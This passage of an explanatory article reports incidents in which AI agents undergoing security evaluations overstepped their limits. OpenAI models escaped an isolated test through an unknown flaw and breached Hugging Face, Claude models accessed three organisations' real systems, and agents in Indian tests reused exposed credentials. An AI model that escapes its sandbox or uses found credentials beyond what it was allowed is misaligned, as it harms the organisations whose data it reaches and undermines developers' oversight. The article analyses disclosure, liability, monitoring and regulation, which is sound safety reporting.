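Blocking most closely fits the test incidents CERT-In described, in which agents used the same exposed credential in separate operations. A developer could keep a list of outside keys that its agents have found and refuse to send them, but this would stop only the second use. A stricter rule that lets agents send only credentials issued for the test would also stop the first use. This rule is harder to enforce because the developer's software has to inspect everything the agent sends.

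Prompt notification might have helped the shop most. In the example, someone else used the same key to copy 4,000 files on 20 August. If the provider had told the shop in May, Arjun could have cancelled the key more than two months before that. Keeping the provider's agent offline would not have stopped the August intruder.

Kanchwala's list doesn't include watching agents while they run. A log helps a developer work out afterwards what happened, but it won't help stop an agent unless a person or program reads it during the run.

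In June, CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* (2026) had already advised technology suppliers to preserve logs, notify affected Indian organisations "at the earliest possible stage" and later share the root cause. But that advice concerns incidents affecting products and services that a supplier has deployed. The furniture shop may never have bought anything from the company whose agent read its files, so the October request covers a case that the June guidelines probably did not.

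### What happened at Hugging Face

CERT-In has not linked the Indian cases to any named company. The best-documented case to compare them with is the July intrusion at Hugging Face, because both sides published accounts of it.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agent it had detected. The agent had reached internal datasets and credentials, but the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards reduced, and the models had taken the test's solutions from Hugging Face's live database.

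Dubach (2026) reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released, but Dubach notes that this doesn't prove the agents couldn't have made one.

Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected systems and improved its detection, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, and told the software's maker about the flaw that had let the models out. It also put stricter controls on its research systems and said these would slow its research.

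OpenAI's test environment had no direct internet access, so the company was already doing much of what CERT-In's first two recommendations call for. The models got out anyway through a previously unknown flaw. Isolation is still worth having, since most agents in most tests presumably don't find such a flaw, but developers can't assume it will hold.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said its models had found publicly exposed credentials and used them on other services. This resembles the Indian cases more closely than the main intrusion does. The models used four accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other evaluations. In two of the four accounts, the models only read data. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners but did not say which countries they were in.

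### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

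| | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | The Indian test incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agents got online | Through an unknown software flaw | The test environment was connected by mistake | Not published |
| Did the organisation notice? | Yes | Two of the three did not | No |
| Who told the public? | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | CERT-In, without names |

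Restricting network access would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. Developers can also check the restriction before a test starts, for instance by trying to open an ordinary website from inside the test environment.

### Who is responsible?

Security executives quoted in the Indian press mostly addressed organisations at risk rather than AI developers. In Business Standard's report, Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis pointed to leaked credentials and unnecessary permissions. Jaydeep Singh, who runs the security company Kaspersky's Indian business, said organisations should treat AI agents as part of their attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker could try to get in. Neither executive said that AI developers were blameless. Their companies sell to organisations that need protecting, so it is natural that they focus on what those organisations should do.

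The other view is that weak security doesn't authorise access. CERT-In came close to this view when it called the access unauthorised even though the credentials worked. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, took a similar position on the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. She said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

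CERT-In holds both views, since it also traced every recent incident to conventional weaknesses. The views don't conflict much, because an organisation that leaves a customer database open has failed its customers no matter who gets in, and a developer whose agent reads the records has still accessed them without permission.

Indian law seems to make the same division. Under section 43 of the Information Technology Act, a person who accesses a computer without the owner's permission can be liable for compensation, and the section has no exception for computers with leaked passwords. Under section 43A, a company can be liable if its negligent security for sensitive personal data causes someone a wrongful loss. It is unclear how a court would apply section 43 to a developer whose agent acted against instructions.

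Intent matters more for criminal liability, because section 66 applies only to someone who acts dishonestly or fraudulently. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

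How much blame a developer deserves also depends on how its agent got online. OpenAI tried to keep its models off the internet, while Anthropic left the connection open by mistake. In the Indian cases, the developers may have connected their agents on purpose, since CERT-In said the testing took place "on the internet". That can be reasonable, because an agent that researches suppliers on the web needs web access to be tested properly. But a developer that deliberately connects its agent knows it may find strangers' keys, and so has less excuse for not blocking the agent from using them.

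### What developers have changed

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes better monitoring and alerts, more work on alignment (training models to act as their developers intend) and a central process for handling incidents. OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. This could catch an agent that is considering using someone else's key before it does so, if the agent writes the idea down.

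Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity evaluations, notified the three organisations and strengthened its controls, according to Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*.

It is hard to tell whether such changes work, because the incidents are rare. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found six that were part of the three incidents, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. That is about one run in 23,500. If each run carried that risk independently, a developer that changed nothing would still have about a 65% chance of completing another 10,000 runs without an incident.

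### Relying on companies to come forward

The Indian organisations depended on AI providers to review their own tests, and Anthropic's case shows that a provider might easily fail to do so. Its earliest incidents took place in April, but it found them only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026). Without that disclosure, Anthropic might not have reviewed its tests for months.

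Anthropic then encouraged other AI companies to do similar reviews. Those reviews may have led to the disclosures to CERT-In, which would fit the timing, but CERT-In did not say what prompted the disclosures.

An industry pattern of AI models reaching real systems during security evaluations now looks likely. In July, after Anthropic's announcement, Lowenstein Sandler fairly concluded that two disclosures in nine days showed the risk was no longer hypothetical but did not establish a pattern. Since then, Martin has reported that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations, and CERT-In has received its own disclosures.

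A company that discloses an incident also decides how much detail to give. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail from OpenAI about the Hugging Face incident, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared a 23-page account from Hugging Face with a much less detailed update from OpenAI. OpenAI brought in outside reviewers, including the AI evaluators METR and Redwood Research, and eventually published a technical report of more than 30 pages.

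Public pressure may have helped there, and Hugging Face had its own records to publish. In the Indian cases, outsiders don't know which providers to pressure, and the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything, so they may have few records to compare with a provider's account.

### The European inquiry

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for the most capable models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October about the July disclosures. Bot Mutiny, relaying a Euronews report, says the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had entered any organisations based in the EU.

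As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as already "investigating" the companies in October, which is true only in the loose sense that it was asking questions. No report connects the inquiry to the Indian cases.

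The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the Act, but may not have the power to do so here. The Act exempts research activities, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied to the incidents at all. Bloomberg's sources suggested that it could still apply if the incidents counted as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the exemption does apply, the Act will do little to regulate tests in which developers deliberately reduce a model's safeguards.

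Heavy fines could also make companies less willing to look for incidents. A developer that reviews 141,006 runs and publishes three incidents gives a regulator evidence that the developer would not have if it had never checked. India's six-hour reporting rule has a similar weakness, because the six hours begin only when someone notices an incident. A regulator could require developers to review their past runs, and treat late or missing disclosures more harshly than prompt ones. Kanchwala's list of CERT-In's requests includes keeping logs and notifying organisations, but not reviewing old logs to find out whom to notify.
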